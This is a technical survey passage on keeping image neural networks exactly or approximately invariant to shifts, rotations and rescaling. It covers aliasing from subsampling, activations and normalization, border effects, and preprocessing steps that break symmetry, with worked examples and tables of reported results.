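A camera rarely moves by a whole number of pixels. We can define a half-pixel shift exactly by treating the pixels as samples of a smooth signal with no frequencies too high for the grid. Only one such signal passes through the samples, and the shifted image takes that signal's values halfway between them. Unlike the averaging of neighbors described earlier, this loses no information, and two half-pixel shifts equal exactly one whole-pixel shift.

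Polyphase sampling has no guarantee for half-pixel shifts, because the values halfway between pixels do not appear on any of its candidate grids. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, tested it in ConvNeXt and found that it raised half-pixel consistency only from 92.0% to 93.2%.

They instead removed aliasing from every layer, including the activation functions. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into a signal wherever the signal crosses zero, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Computing the ReLU on a finer grid reduces the aliasing, but no finite grid removes it. A polynomial is different. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, and a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. The exact activation therefore has four steps:

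1. Resample the signal on a grid that is (d + 1)/2 times finer.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove every frequency that the original grid cannot represent.
4. Return to the original grid.

For a quadratic, the finer grid has 1.5 samples per original pixel. The original signal contains frequencies up to 0.5 cycles per pixel, so its square contains frequencies up to 1. On the finer grid, any frequency f above 0.75 appears falsely as 1.5 − f, which lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The third step removes these false frequencies because it removes everything above 0.5.

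Normalization layers can also break the guarantee. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a normalization layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts if its learned scale and offset do not vary with position. For sub-pixel shifts, the layer must also compute the standard deviation across positions. ConvNeXt divides each pixel by that pixel's own standard deviation, so it meets the whole-pixel condition but not the sub-pixel one.

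Michaeli and colleagues made these changes one at a time. With filtered sampling, polynomials and new normalization, consistency was only 97%. It reached 100% for shifts of both whole and half pixels when they added the finer grid for the activations, which removed the last source of aliasing. Accuracy fell by 1.08 percentage points, which they attribute mainly to the new normalization. When an attacker could pick the worst of many fractional shifts for each image, accuracy stayed at 81.04%, while the accuracy of the version with polyphase sampling fell from 82.11% to 76.31%.

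This guarantee assumes that the pixels properly sample the scene. Michaeli and colleagues point out that a camera's lens removes the highest frequencies before the sensor records the image, which supports the assumption, although the camera's later processing is not linear. When software shifted the images by averaging neighboring pixels, the network was more robust than the others but no longer exactly invariant.

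Aliasing also matters for networks that produce images, such as the U-Net. *UNet-AF* (2026) describes how sub-pixel equivariance keeps texture from sticking to the pixel grid in generated images, and applies filtered activations and sampling to the U-Net.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*. This amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes what every patch contains. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) identify position encodings and attention within fixed windows as two further causes of sensitivity to shifts. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) choose the patch grid and the windows by their content, as in polyphase sampling.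 This keeps the guarantee exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

Ordinary attention can break the guarantee for shifts by part of a pixel. It computes three tables from the tokens, Q, K and V, each with a row for each position and a column for each feature, and outputs softmax(QKᵀ)V. QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of positions, and applying the softmax to it, like applying a ReLU, creates frequencies that the grid cannot represent. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, prove that attention of the form Q f(KᵀV) is equivariant to whole and fractional shifts for any function f. The proof has three steps.

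1. Each column of Q, K and V is a weighted sum of the input's columns, with the same weights at every position, so it shifts with the image.
2. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies a column of K by a column of V, position by position, and adds up the products. A whole-step shift only reorders them. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) give 3, and so do the shifted columns (0, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). A fractional shift τ multiplies the wave of frequency ω in the first column by e^(iωτ), and its partner in the product by e^(−iωτ). These factors cancel, so KᵀV does not change, and neither does f(KᵀV).
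3. Each column of the output is a sum of columns of Q with these unchanging weights, so it shifts with the image.

They built this into XCiT, a transformer that already used a similar kind of attention and made its tokens with strided convolutions. They reduced the stride of these convolutions to 1 and added filtered sampling after them. But they kept XCiT's GELU activations, computed on a finer grid, because polynomial activations lowered the accuracy of a small version from 70.4% to 65.8%. The finished network is therefore only approximately invariant.

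| Network, trained on ImageNet | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, polyphase sampling | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.04% | 100% | 100% | 418 hours |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
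| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The smaller XCiT-Nano shows the same pattern. Its alias-free version had consistencies of 99.2% for whole-pixel shifts and 98.7% for half-pixel shifts, compared with 100% and 87.5% for polyphase sampling. If an application involves only whole-pixel shifts, polyphase sampling is exact and takes much less compute. Half-pixel tests somewhat overstate its consistency under fractional shifts, because two images that have both moved by half a pixel differ by a whole number of pixels, and polyphase sampling treats them identically. With finer fractions, more pairs of images differ by a fraction of a pixel, so polyphase sampling can fail in more cases.

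Most of the extra training time comes from converting images between pixels and frequencies, which current graphics processors do slowly. Michaeli and colleagues expect specialized code to reduce that time.

### Borders and position encodings reveal location

A filter that overlaps the edge of an image needs values for the missing pixels, and most networks use zeros. This lets a network work out where an object is. For example, a filter that copies the value of the neighbor on the right turns the row (0, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1, 0). It turns the row (1, 0, 0, 0) into all zeros, because the copied value would land outside the row. Global max-pooling then gives 1 for a dot at the right end and 0 for a dot at the left end, even though the layer has a stride of 1.

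In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter to tell whether a picture was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner. A shift-invariant network could do no better than chance, but this one was always right.

The effect reaches far from the border, because each layer passes it further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert put small pictures at one of two locations on a black canvas, then added wider and wider black borders around it. ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard 224 by 224 image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the network can use location anywhere in the image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam et al., 2021) also identifies zero padding as a key source of position information and reports that two rows of padding provide more of it than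 one.

Location can help on ordinary test sets, because photographers tend to frame pictures with sofas near the bottom and sky near the top. A network that relies on this may misclassify a sofa that appears higher up.

One remedy is *circular padding*, which fills the missing pixels from the opposite edge. In the example, the copied value then reappears at the other end of the row, and the maximum is 1 in both cases. All the networks with 100% consistency in the tests above used circular padding. Another remedy is to make the output larger than the image, so that the filter applies every weight to every pixel and no result falls outside the output.

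Transformers often receive each patch's position as part of their input. An *absolute position encoding* adds a different learned list of numbers to the token at each position, so the same patch produces a different token after it moves. Encodings that depend only on the distance between two tokens avoid this for shifts by whole patches, but smaller shifts still change the contents of the patches. Some transformers may not need a position encoding. When Michaeli and Soudry removed the one in XCiT-Nano, which also contains convolutions, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 70.7%.

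### Why real camera motion is harder

No network can guarantee the same answer for every camera movement, because camera motion, unlike a cyclic shift, can move the object out of the frame.

Edge effects also weaken methods that are exact for cyclic shifts. With zero padding and randomly placed crops, a ResNet-18 with polyphase sampling was 95.12% consistent on CIFAR-10. Using the strongest blur instead gave 95.13%, and combining the two gave 96.25%.

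Shifman and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed in view. They moved the cropping window one pixel in whichever direction did the most harm and recorded whether the predicted class changed. They also checked whether the shift changed which of 1,300 pictures from the same class best matched the network's internal representation of the image.

| Network | Predicted class changes | Best match changes |
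|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| DINOv2, trained on a very large collection | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The alias-free network loses its guarantee but remains the most stable of the three. The matching test is much stricter than the class test because an image can be mistaken for a similar one of the same class. It is also more relevant to image search.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining and works like canonicalization. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of a chosen size within the image, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. After a small camera movement, most of the crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and movements of up to Δ pixels, the chance that every movement leads to the same crop is at least

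((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The denominator counts the crop positions that occur in at least one of the moved images, and the numerator counts those that occur in all of them. The ratio is squared to account for the two directions. With n = 256, k = 150 and Δ = 1, the bound is (105/109)², or about 93%. It assumes that the highest score is equally likely to be at any position.

Smaller crops make the choice more stable but contain less of the image. With 140-pixel-wide crops from 224-pixel images and a random filter as the scoring rule, the share of DINOv2's best matches that changed fell from 37.6% to 5.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The bound drops to 42% for nine-pixel shifts. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts. It becomes exact for cyclic shifts if crops can wrap around the image edges, because every shifted copy then contains the same set of crops.

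In some applications, real movement has the same effect on the image as a cyclic shift, so the exact guarantee for cyclic shifts applies to what the camera records. Michaeli and colleagues mention panoramic cameras, whose images join up at the sides, and retinal scans with a uniform background. Moving an object over a uniform background is equivalent to a cyclic shift as long as the object stays in the frame.

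## Keeping the guarantee for rotated and rescaled data

Group convolutions can keep the guarantee exactly for quarter-turns, but a layer that skips positions breaks it for some image sizes. Image networks usually keep it only approximately for other rotations and for rescaling.

### A size rule for quarter-turns

A layer with a stride starts in the top-left corner of the picture and moves its window a fixed number of pixels at a time. If the last window stops short of the far edge, the layer skips the remaining pixels. After a quarter-turn, different pixels lie along that edge, so the layer skips a different part of the picture.

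*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) shows how subsampling can break rotation equivariance, using a 5 by 5 image whose pixels hold the numbers 0 to 24, row by row. Max-pooling with 2 by 2 windows and a stride of 2 gives 6, 8, 16 and 18. After the image is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, the same layer gives 21, 11, 23 and 13. The two outputs share no numbers, and their averages are 12 and 17, so global average pooling doesn't restore invariance.

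To find which sizes are safe, we can look at one axis of an image, along which it is i pixels wide, including any padding. The window is k pixels wide and the stride is s. If pixels and windows are numbered from zero, window x covers pixels sx to sx + k − 1, and the last window is number m = ⌊(i − k)/s⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

1. A quarter-turn reverses one of the image's two directions, so pixel p moves to position i − 1 − p.
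2. The contents of window x then start at position i − k − sx.
3. For the layer to be equivariant, these contents must fill window m − x, which starts at sm − sx.

The two starting positions agree only if s⌊(i − k)/s⌋ = i − k, which means that **the stride s must divide the input size i minus the window size k**. Every layer has to meet this condition, and a stride of 1 always does. Mirror reflections require the same condition. In the example, 5 − 2 = 3 is not divisible by 2, but a 6 by 6 image would meet the condition.

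A standard ResNet-18 breaks the rule at its usual input size of 224 pixels. The table shows the image at each of the five layers that halve its size. The first, a convolution, adds three pixels of padding on each side, and the other four add one.

| Layer with a stride of 2 | i − k for a 224-pixel image | i − k for a 225-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 7 by 7 | 230 − 7 = 223 | 231 − 7 = 224 |
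| Max-pooling, 3 by 3 | 114 − 3 = 111 | 115 − 3 = 112 |
| Start of second stage, 3 by 3 | 58 − 3 = 55 | 59 − 3 = 56 |
| Start of third stage, 3 by 3 | 30 − 3 = 27 | 31 − 3 = 28 |
| Start of fourth stage, 3 by 3 | 16 − 3 = 13 | 17 − 3 = 14 |

At 224 pixels, every difference is odd, so the first layer breaks the symmetry. At 225, every difference is even and every layer meets the condition. The shortcut connections, which use 1 by 1 windows with a stride of 2, give the same result. Adding one row and one column of pixels therefore restores the guarantee if the convolutions are group convolutions.

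This rule can conflict with the one for cyclic shifts, where polyphase sampling needs an image size divisible by the total stride. ResNet's total stride is 32, which divides 224 but not 225. Layers whose windows are as wide as their stride avoid the conflict. ConvNeXt, for example, samples with 4 by 4 windows and a stride of 4, then with 2 by 2 windows and a stride of 2, so an image size of 224 pixels satisfies both rules.

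### Networks learn to use the break

An invariant network cannot distinguish an image from its quarter-turned copy. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small group-convolution network to distinguish the two. It had one layer with a 3 by 3 window and a stride of 2, followed by an average over positions and a maximum over orientations. The network learned to do this perfectly with a 32 by 32 image, which fails the rule, but could not with a 33 by 33 image.

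Networks can also learn to use the break in equivariance when the task doesn't require them to distinguish orientations. The researchers trained a group-convolution ResNet-18 on the usual ImageNet classes at 224 pixels and measured its equivariance error during training. The error fell at first. When they lowered the learning rate after 30 passes through the data, it fell further in most of the network but rose rapidly in the last stage, where it ended higher than with random weights.

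ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so orientation can help identify their contents. But the error in the last layer also rose on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images in which orientation should carry no information. This rise did not seem to improve accuracy, according to Edixhoven's 2023 thesis of the same title.

Edixhoven and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by comparing networks whose input size met the rule with networks whose input size did not. "Seen" is accuracy on the ordinary test set, and "unseen" is average accuracy over that test set in all four orientations.

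| Data set | Approximate, unseen | Exact, unseen | Standard, unseen | Approximate, seen | Exact, seen | Standard, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.19% | 93.41% | 52.68% | 94.80% | 93.41% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.82% | 72.28% | 38.62% | 75.00% | 72.28% | 70.09% |
| ImageNet | 60.01% | 72.55% | 48.10% | 72.48% | 72.55% | 70.00% |
| Flowers102 | 83.32% | 86.65% | 68.78% | 86.28% | 86.65% | 82.18% |
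| PatchCamelyon | 86.66% | 87.40% | 82.43% | 87.52% | 87.40% | 85.35% |

The exact networks have the same accuracy in both tests, as the theorem requires. The unseen average includes the upright images, so it understates the loss on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the approximate network averaged 79.19%, with 94.80% on upright images, so it scored about 74% on the three rotated copies. The same calculation gives about 39% for the standard network.

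On upright CIFAR images, the approximate networks scored 1.39 and 2.72 percentage points higher than the exact ones. A developer who chooses the input size by accuracy on an ordinary test set may therefore choose one that breaks the guarantee. On upright handwritten digits, the exact network scored 97.69%, and two approximate ones scored 98.42% and 98.52%. Edixhoven's thesis suggests this may be because the exact network was slightly worse at telling a 6 from a 9.

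The difference disappears when training and test digits both appear at all angles. The exact network then scored 96.89%, and the approximate ones scored 96.87% and 96.92%. Edixhoven and colleagues also found that padding greatly affected accuracy at unseen rotations, but could not explain why.

### Angles between the quarter-turns

A group of n evenly spaced rotations covers every multiple of 360/n degrees, so every angle is within 180/n degrees of a covered one. This maximum gap is 45° for four rotations, 22.5° for eight and 11.25° for sixteen. At angles in between, the network has to rely on what it has learned.

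Even so, an exact guarantee for quarter-turns can help a network generalize to other rotations from a narrow range of training angles. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by an average of 45°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and tested them at all angles. The network with the exact guarantee became almost invariant to every rotation, while the others lost much of their accuracy at angles absent from training. This is probably because quarter-turns map the training angles to ranges around 135°, 225° and 315°, which together with the original range cover most of the circle.

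Adding more orientations to the group does not fully solve the problem, because a square grid has no exact 45° rotation. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has a 1 in the middle of its top row and zeros elsewhere. Rotating it clockwise by 45° with ordinary interpolation puts 0.59 in the top-right corner and 0.21 in each of the two cells beside it. A second 45° rotation leaves 0.38 in the middle of the right-hand column, where a single 90° rotation would put 1.

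In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) measured how this affects spiking networks, whose units accumulate input over several time steps and send a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Their equivariance error is the difference between the outputs from transforming before and after the network, as a fraction of the output's size. In an untrained three-block stack with the four quarter-turns, the error stayed between 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ at every depth, about the level of rounding error. With eight rotations, it was 0.037 after the first block and 0.32 after the third. The fraction of pulses that disagreed rose from 7.4% to 18.9%, compared with none of about two million for quarter-turns.

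Running the eight-rotation stack for 16 steps instead of 4 also raised its error from 0.16 to 0.64. The corresponding classifier's accuracy rose from 93.42% to 96.35% on upright digits, but its average accuracy over the eight orientations fell from 87.21% to 82.41%.

Steerable convolutions reduce the error but don't remove it. For a pair of layers with eight rotations, Luu and colleagues measured an error of 0.242 with interpolated filters and 0.160 with steerable ones. With sixteen rotations, the errors rose to 0.379 and 0.192.

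They also trained ordinary, non-spiking networks on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rotations in the group.

| Network and test rotations | KMNIST, upright training | KMNIST, rotated training | CIFAR-10, upright training | CIFAR-10, rotated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, four | 35.28% | 79.57% | 46.73% | 73.02% |
| Group convolution, four | 91.61% | 91.62% | 79.81% | 79.72% |
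| Ordinary, eight | 24.05% | 72.86% | 38.96% | 67.51% |
| Group convolution, eight | 56.12% | 92.12% | 64.92% | 78.37% |

Training on rotated copies barely changed the group-convolution network's accuracy for quarter-turns, as expected when the symmetry is exact. For eight rotations, this training raised accuracy by 36 points on KMNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. A network with eight orientations therefore still needs data augmentation, although its approximate symmetry gives it a large advantage over an ordinary network.

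### How large the grid error is

*Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026), which analyzes a method for dividing images into regions, describes the error from rotation as zero at quarter-turns and largest near 45°. It also shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing between pixels, so doubling the resolution of the same scene should roughly halve the error.

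*Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) finds that a whole network's error at arbitrary angles depends mainly on pixel spacing and the number of orientations, and that more orientations reduce it. Luu and colleagues found larger errors with sixteen rotations, but they tested each network only at the rotations in its own group, and they used small filters, which cannot represent fine differences in angle. More orientations leave smaller gaps between the covered angles, but the filters must be large enough to distinguish neighboring orientations.

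Filter size matters in other designs too. *GMR-Conv* (2025) builds each filter from rings around its center, so the ideal filter looks the same at every angle. Smaller filters had a larger error on rotated images because a ring drawn on a few pixels isn't round. Smoothing the rings reduced the error. *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a formula that covers every rotation instead of a finite set of angles. The paper still predicts numerical errors away from quarter-turns and recommends larger filters to reduce them.

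Using more angles may also fail to help if the interpolation is too crude. Kundu and Kondor bound the equivariance that steerable layers lose in practice, and part of their bound comes from sampling angles. Doubling the number of angles halves this part with linear interpolation, but does not reduce it at all with nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies the closest value.

### Mistakes that break even quarter-turns

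Spiking networks can also lose equivariance for reasons unrelated to the grid. Each spiking unit has a threshold and a leak rate, and designers often let each unit learn its own values. Luu and colleagues prove that a layer of such units stays equivariant only if these values are the same at all the places that a rotation exchanges. Giving all four orientations the same map of thresholds is not enough, because a rotation also moves positions in the image. If the layer must also respect shifts, each channel has to use one threshold and one leak rate at every position.

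Varying the thresholds and leak rates by only 1% between orientations raised the error after three blocks from 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.197. Unequal thresholds caused errors from the first time step, but unequal leak rates caused none until the second, because there is nothing to leak at the first. A single-step test would therefore miss the errors caused by unequal leak rates.

A test that uses only half-turns can also miss a sign error in the code, so it cannot establish that the network is equivariant to the whole group. If a group convolution rotates its filters the wrong way in later layers, the result is wrong for quarter-turns but still correct for half-turns, because rotating an image 180° in either direction gives the same picture.

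### Why activation functions create new frequencies

A layer can represent its response as a sum of waves in the angle α, such as 3 + 2 cos α, instead of storing a separate response for each angle. If no wave has a frequency above K, the response is *band-limited* and 2K + 1 numbers describe it completely. Rotating the input by γ replaces α with α − γ, and the layer can calculate the new numbers exactly for any γ. Convolutions keep the response band-limited, but an activation function can add frequencies above K.

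Suppose the response is cos α, so K = 1 and three numbers are enough to describe it. The activation squares the response, which gives ½ + ½ cos 2α. If the layer evaluates this only at 0°, 120° and 240°, it gets 1, ¼ and ¼. The wave ½ + ½ cos α has the same values at those angles, so the layer records the frequency-2 wave as a wave of frequency 1.

The false wave also turns in the opposite direction to the input. If the input turns by 30°, the square becomes ½ + ½ cos(2α − 60°). At the three sampled angles this equals ½ + ½ cos(α + 60°), so the recorded wave turns 60° the other way. Five samples are enough to distinguish the wave of frequency 2 from lower frequencies, so the layer can remove it. The output is then the constant ½ for every rotation of the input, so the layer is exactly equivariant here.

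*General Nonlinearities in SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs* (Franzen and Wand, 2021) gives the general rule. As in the alias-free networks for shifted images, a polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies, so if a response contains frequencies up to K, 2DK + 1 samples are enough to calculate a polynomial of degree D exactly. Their networks stored nine numbers per response (K = 4), so 17 samples are enough for a quadratic and 33 for a polynomial of degree 4. To keep pixel errors out of the measurements, they converted the images to point clouds, which can be rotated by any angle with only rounding error.

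The measurements followed the rule. With polynomial activations, the error dropped sharply to the level of rounding error once there were enough samples, and more samples did not reduce it further. With a ReLU, the error declined only gradually. The average error in the network's output reached about 10⁻⁵ with feasible oversampling, using up to 512 coefficients.

The remaining error hardly affected accuracy in recognizing rotated digits. The test error was 0.685% for a ReLU with many extra samples, 0.689% with few, and 0.690% for either polynomial. An activation that changes the strength of each wave but not its direction is exact without extra samples, but its test error was 0.980%. Franzen and Wand recommend polynomials for physical simulations, where a broken symmetry can violate a conservation law. They had to limit the size of the responses because polynomials grow so quickly that training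 can become unstable.

Another solution is to turn the sampling angles with the input. In the example, the layer would evaluate the turned response at 30°, 150° and 270°, and get 1, ¼ and ¼ again. The false wave would remain, but it would turn with the input as a real one should. *Adaptive Sampling for Continuous Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Inal and Cesa, 2024) proves that this makes the activation exactly equivariant with any number of samples, if an equivariant layer chooses the sampling points. More samples can still improve accuracy, because the false waves distort the features even when they turn correctly.

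### The same problem on a sphere

Global weather data and maps of the sky are signals on a sphere. *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Mulder, Price and colleagues, 2026) represents these signals as sums of waves on the sphere and measures the equivariance error of each part of its networks, using 100 random signals and 100 random rotations in double precision. The second column of errors is for layers that also store a value for each direction at every point.

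| Operation | Error on the sphere | Error with directions stored |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Whole U-Net without activations or normalization | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ReLU | 0.453 | 0.592 |
| Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU | 0.581 | 1.047 |
| Swish applied only to magnitudes | Not reported | 0.0885 |
| Group normalization | 0.013 | 0.0033 |

An error of 1 means the mismatch is as large as the output. All of these activations would be exactly equivariant on a continuous sphere, so their errors come from aliasing. The random signals had energy up to the highest frequency the grid can represent, which probably makes the aliasing worse than it would be for smoother data.

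Normalization has a second fault when the signal is a vector field such as wind. Weather data give the wind's components relative to local north and east, and those directions change from place to place. The average of the components therefore depends on where the poles are, and subtracting it breaks the symmetry no matter how fine the grid is. Mulder and colleagues suggest a version of normalization that would not subtract the average.

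Even if a paper calls its convolutions exactly equivariant, the network as a whole may therefore not be. Mulder and colleagues' trained networks classified digits at unseen rotations with about 99% accuracy, but the team did not measure the networks' equivariance.

### Keeping fewer orientations

Storing many orientations takes memory, so a designer may keep only some of them in later layers. This subsamples the group, much as a stride subsamples positions, and can cause the same aliasing.

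If a layer's responses at eight orientations, 45° apart, follow 3 + 2 cos θ, keeping every second one gives 5, 3, 1 and 3. Their mean is 3, and half the difference between the first and third is 2, which is enough to recover the whole wave, including the missing value of 4.41 at 45°. But cos 3θ gives 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the four remaining angles, exactly as cos θ does, so the layer has to remove that frequency before it discards any orientations.

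*Group Downsampling with Equivariant Antialiasing* (Rahman and Yeh, 2025) extends this idea to any finite group. "Every second member" has no obvious meaning when a group contains both rotations and reflections. For the eight symmetries of a square, one could keep the four rotations and no reflections, or the half-turn and some of the reflections. Rahman and Yeh's method selects the second option because it preserves transformations of both kinds. They also prove a sampling theorem that gives the condition under which the remaining values determine the discarded ones, and they construct an equivariant filter that removes the parts of a signal that violate this condition.

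In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this kind of sampling improved accuracy, preserved equivariance better and made the networks smaller. But a ReLU after the sampling layer can create frequencies that the smaller group cannot represent, so the rest of the network is not guaranteed to be exact at the discarded orientations.

### Changes of scale

Enlargements and reductions of an infinite, perfectly sharp image form a group, since any two combine into a third and each can be undone. On a real image, neither can be fully undone. Halving the image's width and height merges each block of four pixels into one, and enlarging it again does not restore the detail. Doubling its width and height pushes three quarters of its area out of the frame.

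Rotations repeat after 360°, but an image can be enlarged or shrunk without limit, so a network can compare only a finite range of sizes. The usual construction runs the same network on several resized copies of the image, called scale channels, and takes the maximum of the outputs.

Suppose that channels with magnifications of ½, 1, 2 and 4 give an object scores of 2, 7, 5 and 1. If the object becomes twice as large, the first channel receives the input that the second received before, and the scores become 7, 5, 1 and a new number. The maximum is still 7 unless the new number is larger. If the object becomes four times as large, the scores become 5, 1 and two new numbers, and the original 7 is lost.

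The guarantee therefore holds only while the best-matching size stays inside the range of the channels and the new scores at the end stay low. Image size also limits the usable range. If a network needs an object to be at least 14 pixels tall and the image is 112 pixels tall, the range is at most a factor of 8, however many channels the network has. The channels cover sizes between them only approximately, just as a rotation group only approximately covers angles between its members. If neighboring channels are a factor of 2 apart, a size between them can differ from the nearest channel by a factor of up to about 1.41.

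In *Scale-Invariant Scale-Channel Networks* (2021), Jansson and Lindeberg tested networks on image sizes absent from training. Some channels in these networks process a small central region in full detail, and others process larger regions more coarsely. After training on digits of a single size, the networks performed almost equally well over a range of sizes spanning a factor of 8, as long as the image had enough resolution and the digits stayed clear of the borders. One earlier scale-channel design did no better than an ordinary network at unseen sizes, so having several channels is not enough alone.

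In 2024, Perzanowski and Lindeberg extended such tests to resized versions of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Their networks used smooth filters at several scales and generalized well to test sizes that were absent from training and varied by a factor of 4. A claim of scale invariance should therefore state the range of sizes it covers.

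## Preprocessing and other pipeline steps that break the symmetry

The guarantee covers a model's final answer only if every step from the raw input to that answer respects the symmetry, just as every layer of an equivariant network must. Suppose preprocessing turns a raw input x into p(x). If p(gx) differs from g p(x), then p(gx) may lie outside the orbit of p(x), in which case the network's symmetry no longer relates its outputs for x and gx. Steps after an equivariant network can also break the symmetry, but steps after an invariant network cannot, because they receive the same value for x and gx.

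*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the steps before the equivariant network matter in a simulated robot arm. Its controller passes camera images through an ordinary pretrained network, and an exactly rotation-equivariant network then chooses the movements. After training on unrotated scenes, the controller succeeded 46.0% of the time across 13 test angles from −30° to 30°, little better than the 41.5% of a controller with no built-in symmetry. Adding a step that turns the camera image back to a standard view raised success to 90.4%.

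### Scaling each axis separately

Many data loaders divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the training set. If the standard deviations are 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, the loader turns the point (1, 0) into (0.5, 0) but leaves its quarter-turn rotation, (0, 1), unchanged. The resulting points are at different distances from the origin, so no rotation about the origin maps one to the other, and even a perfectly rotation-invariant network can give them different outputs.

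Dividing both coordinates by the same factor fixes this. With a factor of 1.58, the root mean square of the two spreads, both points are at distance 0.63. *Isometric Transformation Invariant and Equivariant Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) gives the same rule for vectors and tensors: dividing by a single standard deviation over all components preserves the symmetry, but dividing each component by its own standard deviation can break it.

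A test can miss this fault if it rotates the whole data set and then recalculates the spreads. After a quarter-turn, the spreads become 1 and 2, so the point (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5) and the pipeline seems to work. After a 45° rotation, both spreads are 1.58, and the same point ends up at distance 0.63 from the origin instead of 0.5. In use, the spreads stay fixed at their training values, so a test should keep them fixed too.

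Axes need a common scaling factor only if the group mixes them. For cars on a road, the relevant rotations are about the vertical axis, so the two horizontal coordinates must share a factor, but height can have its own. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) scaled all three coordinates of recorded car trajectories separately and noted that this breaks the rotation symmetry. The damage was mild because the two horizontal spreads were similar, and networks with symmetry about the vertical axis still predicted better than the others. If an application needs different factors in directions that the group mixes, each cloud can be scaled along its principal axes, which rotate with the cloud.

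The positions a model predicts should be scaled by the same factor as the positions it observes. Suppose software divides observed positions by 2 and multiplies predicted ones by 3. Moving the scene by 2 meters shifts the network's input by 1, so a shift-equivariant network shifts its output by 1, which the software converts into 3 meters instead of 2. *EquiBot* (2024), a robot controller with built-in symmetry to rotations, shifts and changes of size, normalizes all its three-dimensional vectors together.

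Villar and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to compute a single scale from quantities with different units. They suggest choosing a length L and a time T, then dividing lengths by L, times by T and accelerations by L/T².

### Centering and sizing

Subtracting a point cloud's own center from each point does not break the symmetry. If every point x moves to Rx + t, where R is a rotation and t a shift, the center m moves to Rm + t. The centered point x − m therefore becomes R(x − m), which is rotated but not shifted.

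Subtracting a fixed mean μ, calculated once from the training set, turns a rotated input Rx into Rx − μ instead of R(x − μ). For positions, the two results differ by the same shift at every point, so this can change the output of a network that is invariant only to rotations about the origin, but not of one that is also invariant to shifts.

Subtracting a training-set average from velocities or forces also breaks the symmetry, because adding a constant to them changes the physical situation. Suppose the average velocity of cars in the training set is 10 meters per second east. Subtracting this average changes the velocity of an eastbound car at that speed to (0, 0), and that of a northbound car at the same speed to (−10, 10), which is a speed of 14.1. Villar and colleagues conclude that the subtracted vector must rotate with the input vectors. The mean velocity of the cars in the same scene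 meets this requirement.

Batch normalization can also break the symmetry inside the network, because it averages over examples in different orientations. Deng, Litany and colleagues point out in Vector Neurons that two features facing in opposite directions would average to zero. Their layer normalizes the vectors' lengths without changing their directions.

Scaling objects to a standard size also requires a measure of size that doesn't change under rotation. Software often uses the longest side of the bounding box, the smallest upright box around an object. For a rod of length 1, that side is 1 when the rod lies flat but only 0.71 when it is tilted 45°, so dividing by it stretches the tilted rod to 1.41. Dividing by the greatest distance from the center gives the same size at every angle.

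### Resizing and cropping images

Suppose a camera takes pictures 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and software resizes them to 224 by 224. Widths shrink to 56% and heights to 75%, so a pencil 100 pixels long becomes 56 pixels long if it is horizontal and 75 if it is vertical. The resizing breaks the symmetry for objects that turn in front of the camera.

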